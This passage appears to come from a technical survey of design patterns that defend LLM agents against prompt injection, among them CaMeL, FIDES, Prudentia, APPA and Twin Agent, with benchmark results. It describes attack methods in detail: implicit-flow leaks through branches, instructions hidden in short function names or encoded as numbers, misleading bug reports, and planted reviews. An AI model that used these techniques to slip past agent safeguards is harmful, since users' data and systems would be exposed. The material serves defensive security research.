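| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. | It can't use what an action returns or do anything the developers left off the list. |
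| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted content. | It can't change the plan in response to what it finds, and injections can still alter the inputs to planned calls. |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document, and a final step combines their restricted answers. | Details that don't fit the permitted answers are lost, and a document can still misrepresent itself. |
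| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted content only as variables or restricted answers. | It can't respond freely to the content, and the values it passes on may be false. |
| Code-then-execute | The privileged model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data. | The program must provide for every case in advance, and the data can still corrupt values. |
| Context-minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer. | The answer can't reflect anything in the prompt that an earlier step failed to record. |

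Map-reduce is a special case of the Dual LLM pattern, and code-then-execute, which CaMeL uses, extends the Dual LLM approach. Context-minimization addresses a different threat, a malicious prompt from the user. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. If the system turns the request into a database query and then deletes the customer's prompt, the prompt can't influence the quote.

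Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten example applications, reasoning from the designs rather than measuring attacks. They expect the Dual LLM pattern to limit an email assistant only slightly, because a stranger's email should rarely determine what the assistant does next.

For an assistant that organizes files, they find that a fixed plan isn't enough. Even if the plan allows only searching for files and moving them, an injection could use those two commands to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. They prefer to have a separate model read each file and return a restricted answer, such as one of several categories. A malicious file can then affect only what happens to that file.

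One example combines several ideas to compare job applicants. The privileged model writes a template, such as "[candidate] is the best because they have [number] more years of experience," and a program to calculate the number. Quarantined models extract the years of experience from each résumé separately. A candidate can still trick the quarantined model reading their résumé into reporting too many years, but can't insert a new instruction into the privileged model's context.

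The coding agent loses the most, because it never sees the explanations or examples that a programmer would rely on. In the paper's safest design for this agent, a quarantined model reduces outside documentation to a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. This design may still be open to attack. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a blog post about the paper, Willison (2025) suggests that an attacker could hide an instruction in a function name. His example fits a command to delete files, and a claim that compliance requires it, into 29 characters.

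## Fixing the plan in advance and tracking where data came from

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") in 2025. It keeps Willison's split between a privileged model and a quarantined one, but the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program before any untrusted content arrives. The controller records where every value in that program came from.

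### A program written from the request alone

The privileged model receives the user's request and a list of available tools, but no emails, files or web pages. It writes its plan in a restricted version of Python, which the researchers chose because models already write Python well. The controller is a custom interpreter that parses the program into a tree and processes it one node at a time, so it can apply extra rules at each step.

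When the program needs a fact from ordinary text, it calls the quarantined model like any other function and specifies the type of answer, such as an email address. The interpreter keeps the answer in an opaque variable.

The interpreter also attaches a capability tag to each value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the tag's two parts. "Sources" records where the value came from, and "Readers" lists who may see it. For example, the readers of a calendar event might be the user and the invitees. The event's description counts as trusted only if the user wrote it. Any value the program derives from an untrusted value is also untrusted.

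Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short function that receives the tool's name, its inputs and their tags. The function returns "allowed" or "denied" with a reason. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, for instance, the policy allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source.

### A tampered address

Take the case of Bob's document again, with meeting notes that an attacker can edit. In simplified form, the program and one possible policy look like this:

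```
notes   = find_meeting_notes()
name    = quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)

policy for send_email(to, attachment):
    if "to" is among the readers of "attachment": allow
    otherwise: ask the user
```

Suppose the document's tag lists the user and Bob as readers. If nobody has tampered with the notes, `address` contains Bob's address and the email goes out. If an injection has made the quarantined model return the attacker's address, the policy check fails because that address isn't among the readers, and the interpreter stops and prompts the user. The same check limits what an attacker can gain by changing the document's name, because the program can send Bob only files he may already read.

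The Sources part of the tag is identical for the true address and the false one because both came from the notes, so it can't show which is correct. Willison describes a simpler policy that allows an email only if the recipient's address is trusted. For this task, that policy would also flag Bob's real address unless the user had already approved it.

### What a fixed plan leaves open

Control-flow integrity is the guarantee that an agent takes only actions laid down in a plan made from trusted input. If plan(q) is the program for request q, and paths(plan(q)) is the set of tool-call sequences the program can produce, then

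calls(q, d) ∈ paths(plan(q)) for every possible content d of the untrusted data.

The guarantee doesn't cover the values that go into each call, which is why CaMeL adds tags.

A tool call can have the right form and still carry values that an attacker chose. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a log from an automated software build. The log may supply the path of the file that failed, but it should never supply the value of the field that marks a change as approved. Type checking wouldn't catch an approval that came from the log, because "approved" is a valid value for that field.

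If the program contains a condition, untrusted content may also determine which branch runs. Likewise, if a plan branches on what a screen shows, an attacker who can change what the screen shows can choose the branch.

### One bit through an if-statement

Branches can also leak private data past the tags. Dongol analyses a plan that can be reduced to two lines:

```
if quarantined(question, notes, email) == 1: send(attacker, "1")
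else: send(attacker, "0")
```

The user's private notes contain either 0 or 1, and the attacker wrote the email. The quarantined model would normally answer from the email alone, but an injection makes it answer 1 exactly when the notes contain 1. The program then sends a constant that the privileged model wrote, so the constant is tagged as public. The policy check passes in both branches, and the attacker learns what the notes contain.

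This is an implicit flow, in which the choice of branch reveals information even though no message contains a private value. One bit can reveal whether a medical test was positive, and a plan that repeats the branch for each incoming email could leak another bit each time.

To close the channel, the interpreter has to add the condition's tags to everything that happens inside the branch. The constant "1" then counts as private, because whether the program reaches it depends on the notes, and the policy blocks sending it. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to do this. The extra tags also affect harmless plans. If the user asks for a calendar event only when an email proposes a meeting, the decision to create the event now depends on untrusted content, and a cautious policy will block it or require approval.

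### FIDES: labels on the conversation

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* introduces Microsoft's FIDES, which doesn't require a complete program. The privileged model requests one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent, and the controller keeps a label on the conversation so far. In general, information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them along as the data moves, and checks them before the data can have an effect.

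Each label has two parts. Its integrity is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and its confidentiality is a set of permitted readers. When a value z depends on x and y, it takes the stricter of each part:

- Integrity: z is trusted only if x and y both are.
- Confidentiality: readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

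Under these rules, a single untrusted email in the conversation makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing part of a tool's result in an opaque variable if that part would make the conversation's label stricter. The model still sees the trusted parts. It can send the hidden parts to a quarantined model or open them, which makes the conversation untrusted.

The controller then enforces two main policies. It allows an action with consequences only if the model chose it in a trusted conversation, and it allows a message to be sent only if every recipient may read its contents. The second policy doesn't prevent an injection from causing a message, but it limits what the message can disclose.

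With these checks on, no AgentDojo attack that broke the policies succeeded, even against an ordinary agent that hid nothing. The difference was in how much useful work each agent could still do. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-4o completed without attacks:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
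| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's utility from about 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered 8 points of that loss. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. The o1 model used variables better than GPT-4o, which had trouble with them in several tasks.

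Many of the remaining failures were intentional. Some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on the data, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks.

No attack succeeded, but this result depends on how the researchers labeled the data. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack in the benchmark could arrive through a field they trusted. A company would have to label its data without knowing the attacks in advance. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if a recent transaction looks suspicious. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines from the model but showed it the amounts, which were labeled as trusted. The model decided that a large amount was suspicious and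 changed the password, and no policy blocked the change, even though in a real bank an outsider who sends a payment chooses its amount.

FIDES also does not block implicit flows, so an observer may learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. The design deliberately allows this because a stricter guarantee would effectively forbid nearly all publicly visible actions once the agent had read anything private.

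### How many approvals an agent needs

A blocked action needn't end the task if a person can approve it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this complicates comparisons between agents. Researchers had scored defended agents with no approvals allowed against undefended agents that could take any action. Many real products ask the user before most consequential actions, so the useful comparison is how often each design has to ask.

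Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, propose two measures. One is the total number of approvals in the tasks an agent completes. The other is the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each. If v(i) is the number of calls in task i that fail a policy check, then for n tasks

TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with v(i) ≤ k) / n.

Prudentia is a version of FIDES in which the model can see the labels and policies. Before the model opens a variable, it has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it will make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which relabels the data as trusted. Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items that each need a consequential action. If the agent opens the email without an endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls, whereas endorsing the email first means answering only one question.

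On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were:

| Agent | Approvals over all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia had a larger advantage in approvals with o4-mini, needing 19.2 compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks with planted instructions, those instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The legitimate WASP tasks only involve posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never has to read the untrusted text to choose its next step.

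These counts assume that the user approves legitimate requests and rejects malicious ones. A mistaken endorsement can do more harm than mistakenly approving a single call. Once the user endorses a poisoned email, its instructions can influence every later action, and the user loses the repeated chances to notice something odd that come with approving each call. Prudentia offers no similar blanket permission to release private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

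### What the November 2026 proofs establish

A benchmark can show that particular attacks failed, but not that every other attack would. In November 2026, Dongol analyzed what each design still guarantees in the worst case, where the attacker chooses the quarantined model's answers. The Isabelle proof checker verified all of the results. The definitions and proofs run to about 31,600 lines, which Anthropic's Claude models helped write.

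The definition, relative security, is the test that the plain Dual LLM pattern failed. An attack on the real agent must not reveal anything that no input could draw out of the reference agent, which has the same plan and checks but never obeys untrusted content. Write Obs(s, a) for what the attacker observes when the private data is s and the attacker's input is a. An agent is relatively secure if, for every pair s₁ and s₂,

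Obs_real(s₁, a) ≠ Obs_real(s₂, a) for some a implies Obs_ref(s₁, a′) ≠ Obs_ref(s₂, a′) for some a′.

An assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting passes this test even if an injection triggers the reply, because a legitimate request would have revealed the same calendar. The assistant fails if an injection adds a password-reset code to the reply.

Dongol examined 25 small example agents. These are the ones closest to the designs in this section:

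| Design | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dual LLM without tags | Leaks | The quarantined model can quote private notes in a reply that the plan sends. |
| Dual LLM with tags on values | Secure, whatever the quarantined model does | The check refuses every reply based on the notes, including the honest one. |
| The same tags, with a plan that branches on an answer | Leaks | The choice of branch reveals one bit. |
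| Single model that loses the dangerous tools at the first untrusted read | Secure for every plan, if each injection triggers a single call | The plan can't use those tools afterwards either. |
| User approves the next use of a tool | Leaks | An injected call can use up the approval first. |
| User approves the exact message | Secure unless the attacker can observe timing | Only the approved message can go out. |

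The positive result for tags is therefore weaker than it appears. In that example no message reaches the attacker, so nothing can leak. Information would leak if the attacker could see the refused requests, for instance in an error message. Dongol modelled CaMeL's normal mode and left the strict mode, which is meant to handle branches, for future work. There is no proof yet that strict mode closes the channel.

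The definition also has limits. Suppose a service tells anyone whether their guess at a secret number is correct. An injection that makes it reveal the number outright still counts as relatively secure, because for any two numbers, some guess would have distinguished them. Dongol gives a stronger version that rejects this case. The analysis also covers only leaks, so it doesn't address an injection that deletes files without revealing anything. It also doesn't apply to agents such as FIDES, in which the model chooses each call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

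### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call when the program reaches it. If a plan's last step lacks a required approval, the agent does all the earlier work before the interpreter stops it. These checks also can't easily express a rule about the whole run, such as one requiring the agent to close every incident ticket it opens.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the program before any tool runs. It works as follows:

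1. The privileged model writes a program, as in CaMeL.
2. CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite set of states with the possible steps between them. It marks each state with the tool in use and whether its inputs are trusted.
3. A model checker, software that examines every path through the states, compares them with rules in temporal logic.
4. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and revises the program.

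A rule that a direct message must go to a trusted recipient becomes AG(send_direct_message → recipient_trusted), where AG means "in every state on every path". The ticket rule is AG(create_ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)), where AF means "eventually, on every path".

Nikolaou and colleagues reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in this form. The other six depend on facts that aren't known until the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check them during the run. In a simulated security team's workflow, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, including one that never isolated an infected computer, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the seven rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the result shows what the extension adds but is little evidence of how often real plans break such rules.

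CaMeLoT may also reject safe programs because it ignores the conditions in if-statements, treating every branch as possible, and marks data as untrusted whenever it can't determine the source in advance. A wrong rejection usually means one more attempt at writing the program, which wastes less work than stopping halfway through a long task.

### Recovering from a blocked action

Because labels only ever become stricter, an agent that has read one untrusted page may be unable to finish its task. In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), the controller responds to a blocked call with a list of ways to make it permissible. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data can never satisfy a failed check on trust or recipients. The available remedies are:

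- Complete a required earlier step, such as a manager's sign-off.
- Get a one-time approval for that exact call from a person or a preset rule.
- Pass the data through an approved transformation, such as one that removes personal details.
- Do the reading in a temporary branch of the conversation and bring back only a narrowly defined result.

The temporary branch copies the conversation along with its label, so private data stays restricted there. The main conversation's label doesn't change when the agent reads a suspicious page in the branch. Discarding the branch removes the page from the agent's context but can't undo actions taken there, such as sending an email.

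APPA also checks each tool call against the label the conversation would have after the call. One of its test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single operation. A check against the label before the call would allow the email, because the conversation would not yet contain anything private.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. On 20 simulated corporate workflows, APPA completed 87 to 91% of tasks, while two configurations of FIDES completed 36 to 46% and allowed 26 to 35% of attacks. The comparison is unfair to FIDES because its test policies left out several rules the workflows depended on, such as exactly who may receive a document.

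Removing parts of APPA better shows what recovery contributes. With Luna, utility on the workflows fell from 88% to 35% without the suggested remedies and to 56.5% without temporary branches. No attack succeeded in either case, so blocking alone kept the agent safe.

### Policies, labels and approvals

All of these systems need someone to specify what each tool may do. AgentDojo is a small simulation, but it still needed 28 policies for tools that change something and labelling rules for the outputs of 46 other functions. Santos-Grueiro's system requires someone to classify every input field of every tool it protects, and it rejects any call with an unclassified field. In 400 coding runs, the system let no unauthorised action through and completed 231 tasks safely.

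Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't rely on more AI, but he is nervous about any design that requires users to think about security policies. After two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permissions system.

Developers also have to describe what the tools return. CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before it has seen any output, so it needs a description of the fields each result will contain. FIDES needs a label for each field as the data arrives, and it uses wrapper functions around the tools to supply them. A wrong label can defeat the whole scheme, because the checks rely on it. APPA lets developers add labels gradually. It marks the output of an undescribed tool as "unknown" and lets it circulate until a sensitive action depends on it. If no approved procedure can determine the label at that point, APPA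 blocks the action.

Even after someone has written the policies and labels, CaMeL blocks many legitimate requests. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 and blocked 26. The other 22 ran but didn't do what the user had asked. A stronger model would probably complete more of those 22, but better planning would help less with the blocked tasks, because the policy itself often rules out what the user wants.

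A product could ask the user about those 26 tasks instead of refusing them. People who see many such questions tend to approve them without reading, a problem known as confirmation fatigue. CaMeL's researchers list it among the reasons they don't consider prompt injection solved. Labels let an agent ask less often, but the user still has to answer the questions the software couldn't settle. With Bob's document, the user would have to notice that an address taken from the meeting notes isn't Bob's. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from next to each request, but warn that an attacker may try to manipulate what the user sees there.

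## How much the reading agent may tell the deciding agent

Opaque variables keep untrusted text away from the privileged agent, but some tasks, such as fixing a reported bug or finding a time when a colleague is free, depend on what the text means. For these tasks, some information from the text has to cross the trust boundary, and the designer has to decide how much.

### Measuring the channel

If the quarantined agent can send only n possible messages, each message carries at most log₂ n bits. An attacker who takes over that agent can choose only among those n messages. The table compares the channels discussed below, from narrowest to widest.

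| What the privileged agent receives | Possible messages | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the name of an opaque variable | 1 | 0 |
| A yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| The number of the best of three plans | 3 | 1.6 |
| One of 63 calendar slots | 63 | 6.0 |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 |
| Five calendar slots in order | 63⁵ | 29.9 |
| One region of a program's code | about 2³⁵ | 35 |
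| A hint of 100 characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 |
| A hint of 200 characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 |
| A summary of any length | unlimited | unlimited |

The figure for code assumes 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each, and a message that gives the file, the first and last line numbers and one of eight labels. The figures for hints assume the 95 printable characters of ASCII, the basic English character set. If the controller also accepts the more than 150,000 characters in Unicode, a 100-character hint can carry over 1,700 bits, so a limit on length needs a limit on the allowed characters too.

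Each figure is for a single message. An agent that asks 20 yes-or-no questions about the same email gives the attacker 20 bits, enough to select one of about a million combinations of answers. Capacity also doesn't measure harm, since the one-bit answer to "Did the manager approve this invoice?" could release a large payment.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* proposes adding a value's type to its FIDES security label to show how much information the value can carry. The types are ordered by capacity, bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string, where an enum is a choice from a fixed list. A policy can then let a yes or no from an untrusted email influence an action while blocking a string from the same email. In the earlier example of a calendar event that depends on whether an email requests a meeting, the privileged model reads only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts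 the details into an opaque variable, and they go to the calendar tool without the privileged model reading them. An injection could still create a false event or suppress a real one. The AgentDojo tests of FIDES left out these restricted answers because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them.

A design can also keep everything opaque until someone approves it. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, apply this to agents with long-term memory, where text planted in one session can take effect in a later one. A quarantined model searches the untrusted part of the memory and returns opaque variables. The privileged agent can read a value only after a person or a verifying model has confirmed the exact text. Jiang and colleagues proved, with the core of the proof checked by the software Lean, that hidden memory has no other influence. For any two runs ρ₁ and ρ₂ with the same starting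 state, user inputs and random choices,

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) implies Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂),

where DT is everything the confirmation screen displayed, with the decisions made there, and Beh is everything the privileged agent did. The channel is then as wide as whatever the reviewer accepts, and a confirmed paragraph is free text. A confirmation also outlasts its occasion. Once a user has confirmed an address for the email tool, the agent may use that address with that tool again for a different purpose.

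### Four permitted types

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined agent send the privileged agent four kinds of value: integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. A message, which they call a handoff, can combine several of these values. The design enforces the handoff's types with a feature, offered by most model providers, that forces a model's output into a given format. Anything that needs free text goes into an opaque variable.

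The design doesn't limit what the deciding agent may tell the reading agent, on the reasoning that the reading agent can't act on it. That holds only if the reading agent can't send data out, including through web requests.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with and without the split, and attacked them with fixed injections. These are the results in the May 2026 version of the paper:

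| Agent | Model | Test cases | Utility, undefended | Utility, separated | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 500 | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 100 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 180 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The small gains in the first two rows amount to three purchases and one meeting, so the split made no real difference to utility there. On bug fixing, the split agent fixed 42 fewer bugs than the undefended agent, which fixed 123.

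### Scheduling a meeting

Suppose the user wants to meet Bob. The calendar agent arranges the meeting by exchanging emails with him. Its calendar covers seven days, each with nine one-hour slots between 8:00 and 17:00, or 63 slots in all.

1. The privileged agent reads the user's calendar and picks some free times. A separate agent that never sees Bob's emails writes the invitation.
2. Bob replies that he can do Friday at 15:00, in his office.
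3. The quarantined agent reads the email thread. It returns a list of the times Bob suggested, here only "Friday 15:00", and a description of the meeting.
4. The controller stores the description as an opaque variable and gives the privileged agent only the list.
5. If the user is free then, the privileged agent adds the meeting to the calendar, and the controller fills in the description. Otherwise the privileged agent proposes other times.

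In the attack, Bob replies that he is trustworthy and asks for the week's calendar data, including every event's description. The undefended agent, which had the calendar and the email in one context, leaked private descriptions in 63 of 100 threads. In the separated version, the quarantined agent may obey Bob, but it doesn't have the calendar and can answer only with time slots.

Bob can still work out when the user is busy by suggesting one slot after another and seeing which ones the agent declines. The test wouldn't count this as a leak, because it checked only for a marker phrase from the event descriptions. Any scheduling reveals some of this information, but a limit on the number of emails would restrict how much Bob could learn.

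The description is a less obvious risk. The privileged agent can't read it during this negotiation, but Bob's words are saved in the calendar, which the agent reads the next time the user wants a meeting. Unless the controller still treats the stored description as untrusted, an injection could reach the privileged agent then. A test that uses each calendar for only one negotiation can't detect this.

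### Describing a bug without words

A bug report is harder to reduce to fixed types. Jacob and colleagues had to experiment considerably on a separate set of bugs before settling on a format. The quarantined agent reads the report, explores a copy of the code, and returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes of repair, and a list of suspicious code regions. Each region has a file number, a first and last line, and a role, such as "suspected to contain the bug". Software then replaces the file number with the file's name from a list made before the run.

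The next step gives the privileged agent a plan in ordinary language without letting the attacker write any of it. A planning agent sees the handoff and a clean copy of the code, but not the report, and writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge, which can read the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The privileged agent receives that plan and the handoff and makes the repair.

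In the test described earlier, the privileged agent fixed no bugs under strict separation, so passing it a few numbers recovers much of the lost utility. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the wording of real bug reports, which often matters for the repair. For instance, no combination of line numbers and categories could convey that dates before 1900 display incorrectly in one language.

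### Whether a number can carry an instruction

An integer of unlimited size can represent a command, although Jacob and colleagues argue that integers can't because a command needs text. Computers store all text as numbers. If A is 01 and Z is 26, the number 40512052005 spells DELETE, as does the list of ASCII codes 68, 69, 76, 69, 84, 69.

An encoded command would work only if the privileged agent noticed the code, decoded it and treated the result as an instruction. That seems unlikely with current models unless something in the context prompts them to decode it, but this is a weaker guarantee than the paper's "cannot". The experiments didn't test encoded commands, since their injections were plain requests for simple actions such as creating a file.

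The paper proposes a small upper limit on the length of lists to prevent what it calls decoding attacks. The limit matters because longer lists can carry more information. Five calendar slots carry about 30 bits, roughly enough for four printable characters, but a list of 110 slots or 19 code regions can carry as much as a 100-character hint. Single numbers need limits for the same reason. A score from 0 to 10 carries 3.5 bits, but a field that accepts any integer has no maximum capacity, and a provider's format feature may check only that the value is an integer.

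The argument for limiting the reading agent to fixed choices is stronger, because the designer has read every value the deciding agent can receive. But if those values are ordinary words, a long list of them could still form a sentence.

A number can also refer to text. When the bug-fixing agent receives a file number and line numbers, it opens the file and reads those lines. Jacob and colleagues treat the code as trusted, but in a project that accepts contributions from strangers, an attacker could place an instruction in a comment or test file and then use a bug report to direct the agent to it. The handoff would still contain only valid numbers. The claim about integers therefore holds when the ranges are small, the lists are short and the numbers refer only to trusted material.

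### Hints of 100 characters

A designer who uses fixed types has to know in advance which facts will matter. *Twin Agent* (2026), by some of the same researchers, instead allows short hints in ordinary language. Its quarantined Explore Agent sees everything the privileged Safe Agent has done so far, so it can leave out information the Safe Agent already has. The idea comes from residual coding, in which a sender transmits only the difference from what the receiver already has.

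For bug fixing, a step works as follows:

1. Both agents see the instructions, the code, the commands that the privileged agent has run and their output. Only the quarantined agent sees the bug report.
2. The quarantined agent works out which command it would run next. The controller doesn't execute this command.
3. It judges whether the privileged agent could choose the same command without the report. If so, it sends no hint. If not, it sends the missing fact, in at most 100 characters.
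4. The controller truncates or blocks a hint that is too long. A separate model then checks the hint for signs of injection and blocks it if it looks suspicious.
5. The privileged agent, under instructions to treat hints as untrusted background information, chooses a command, and the controller runs it.

In the notation used earlier for the basic split, with trusted material T, untrusted material U and history I, the hint H should bring the privileged agent's action as close as possible to the undefended agent's:

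minimise D(π(T, H, I), π(T, U, I)) subject to length(H) ≤ b,

where D is the difference between the two actions and b is the character limit. The software doesn't compute this minimum. The prompt asks the model to approximate it.

The researchers added injections to 232 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. They also ran 60 business tasks from the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark, and AgentDojo with a 200-character limit. The attacks were ordinary ones that weren't designed for Twin Agent.

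| Benchmark and model | Agent | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
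| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

On bug fixing, hints seem to work much better than fixed types, which lowered the same model's utility by 23 percentage points on a similar set of bugs. The comparison is somewhat harsh on CaMeL, since the researchers cut the number of times it could retry its plan from ten to three, which lowered its utility from about 35%. Twin Agent also did much worse on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, dropping from 90.5% to 66.7%, but gains in the other three settings offset this loss in the average. Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

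It is secure only if attackers can't find an injection that fits in a hint, gets past the detector model and persuades the privileged agent. The researchers tested this with an attack designed for the system. An attacking model refined hints over 100 rounds, and could see the detector's prompt and the privileged agent's responses. None of the 20 resulting hints made the privileged agent take the harmful action in its next step. The researchers then put one of these hints in each bug report, along with the copying instruction described earlier. The quarantined agent always obeyed that instruction.

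Over whole tasks, the combined attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. The detector had let a malicious hint through in 57 cases, so the attack succeeded in about one in five of those. When the researchers reran the 11 cases five times each, the attack never succeeded again, and they attributed the original successes to chance. But an attacker can file more than one bug report. If each report independently had a 4.7% chance of success, 15 reports would give about an even chance of at least one success.

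The researchers also left out attacks spread over several hints, because of the cost. This gap is important because the privileged agent's history keeps earlier hints. An attacker who controls the quarantined agent for 30 steps could send up to 3,000 characters, enough for the long injections that the length limit is meant to block. The detector would have to recognise the pieces one at a time.

Raising the limit on hints from 50 to 200 characters increased both utility and attack success, although the researchers measured utility on only 20 bugs. Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee at any hint length, but it needs little redesign for each new task. This probably matters more to most developers than eliminating the last few percentage points of attack success.

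### Free-text summaries

In the most permissive designs, the quarantined agent writes a free-text summary for the deciding agent. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested this with GPT-5-mini on emails from a public attack competition. They ran 22,899 attacks against a single agent and kept the 649 that made it send an unauthorised email. Two of the 649 (0.31%) succeeded against a pair of agents, one that read email and one that sent it. None succeeded when the summary also had to follow a fixed structure with fields for the sender, subject, body and action items. When a single agent used the same structure, 92 succeeded.

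These results show much less than those for fixed types, although they look almost as good. Some of the structured fields still contained free text, and material from the injection appeared in 63.7% of the summaries. Cheng and Tsao call the split a hard constraint that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. This is true of the reading agent, which has no tool for sending email. But the agent that can send email reads text that an attacker influenced, and whether it follows the attacker's instructions depends only on the model's behaviour.

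The people who wrote the attacks were also trying to fool a single agent, so they had no reason to make an injection survive a summary. Cheng and Tsao didn't test attacks written for two agents. Since Twin Agent's reading agent followed the bug report's instructions about what to copy, an attacker who knew about the summary could probably get an injection through to the deciding agent intact.

### Right type, wrong value

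One of the hints that defeated Twin Agent was a bug report that contained no instruction. According to the report, a file failed to load because a certain string was missing from its end. The privileged agent inspected the file, found that the string was missing, and set out to fix the supposed bug by adding the string, which was the attacker's goal.

This can also happen with fixed types. A false bug report could lead the quarantined agent to name the lines that check a user's password and choose the category "incorrect conditional logic". Every value would be valid, but the privileged agent might then weaken a check that worked correctly. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that misleading handoffs can do harm, but consider such deception a separate problem from prompt injection.

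In their shopping agent, the quarantined agent reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent uses the median of each score and the number of reviews. This limited channel can protect against a single planted review but not against many. If a product has five genuine reviews with support scores of 8 or 9, one planted review with a score of 0 leaves the median at 8 or above, but six bring it down to 0. The experiment put an injection in only one review per product, so it didn't test the more obvious attack of posting many.

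*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) argues that language models could make industrial-scale review fraud trivial, and reports that neither people nor machines can tell the fakes from real reviews. Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to the preferences of AI buyers. In the simulated marketplace of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), small changes of this kind could substantially increase a product's market share. The separated shopping agent has no protection against this, because it isolates only the reviews, and its privileged agent directly reads the rest of the product page, including the seller's description.

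Qu and colleagues call the missing property judgment integrity, which, as described earlier, means that irrelevant material should not change an agent's decision. They say CaMeL fully protects instructions and data flow but does not protect judgment, because its checks apply to tool calls and an agent can make a biased assessment without making an unauthorised call.

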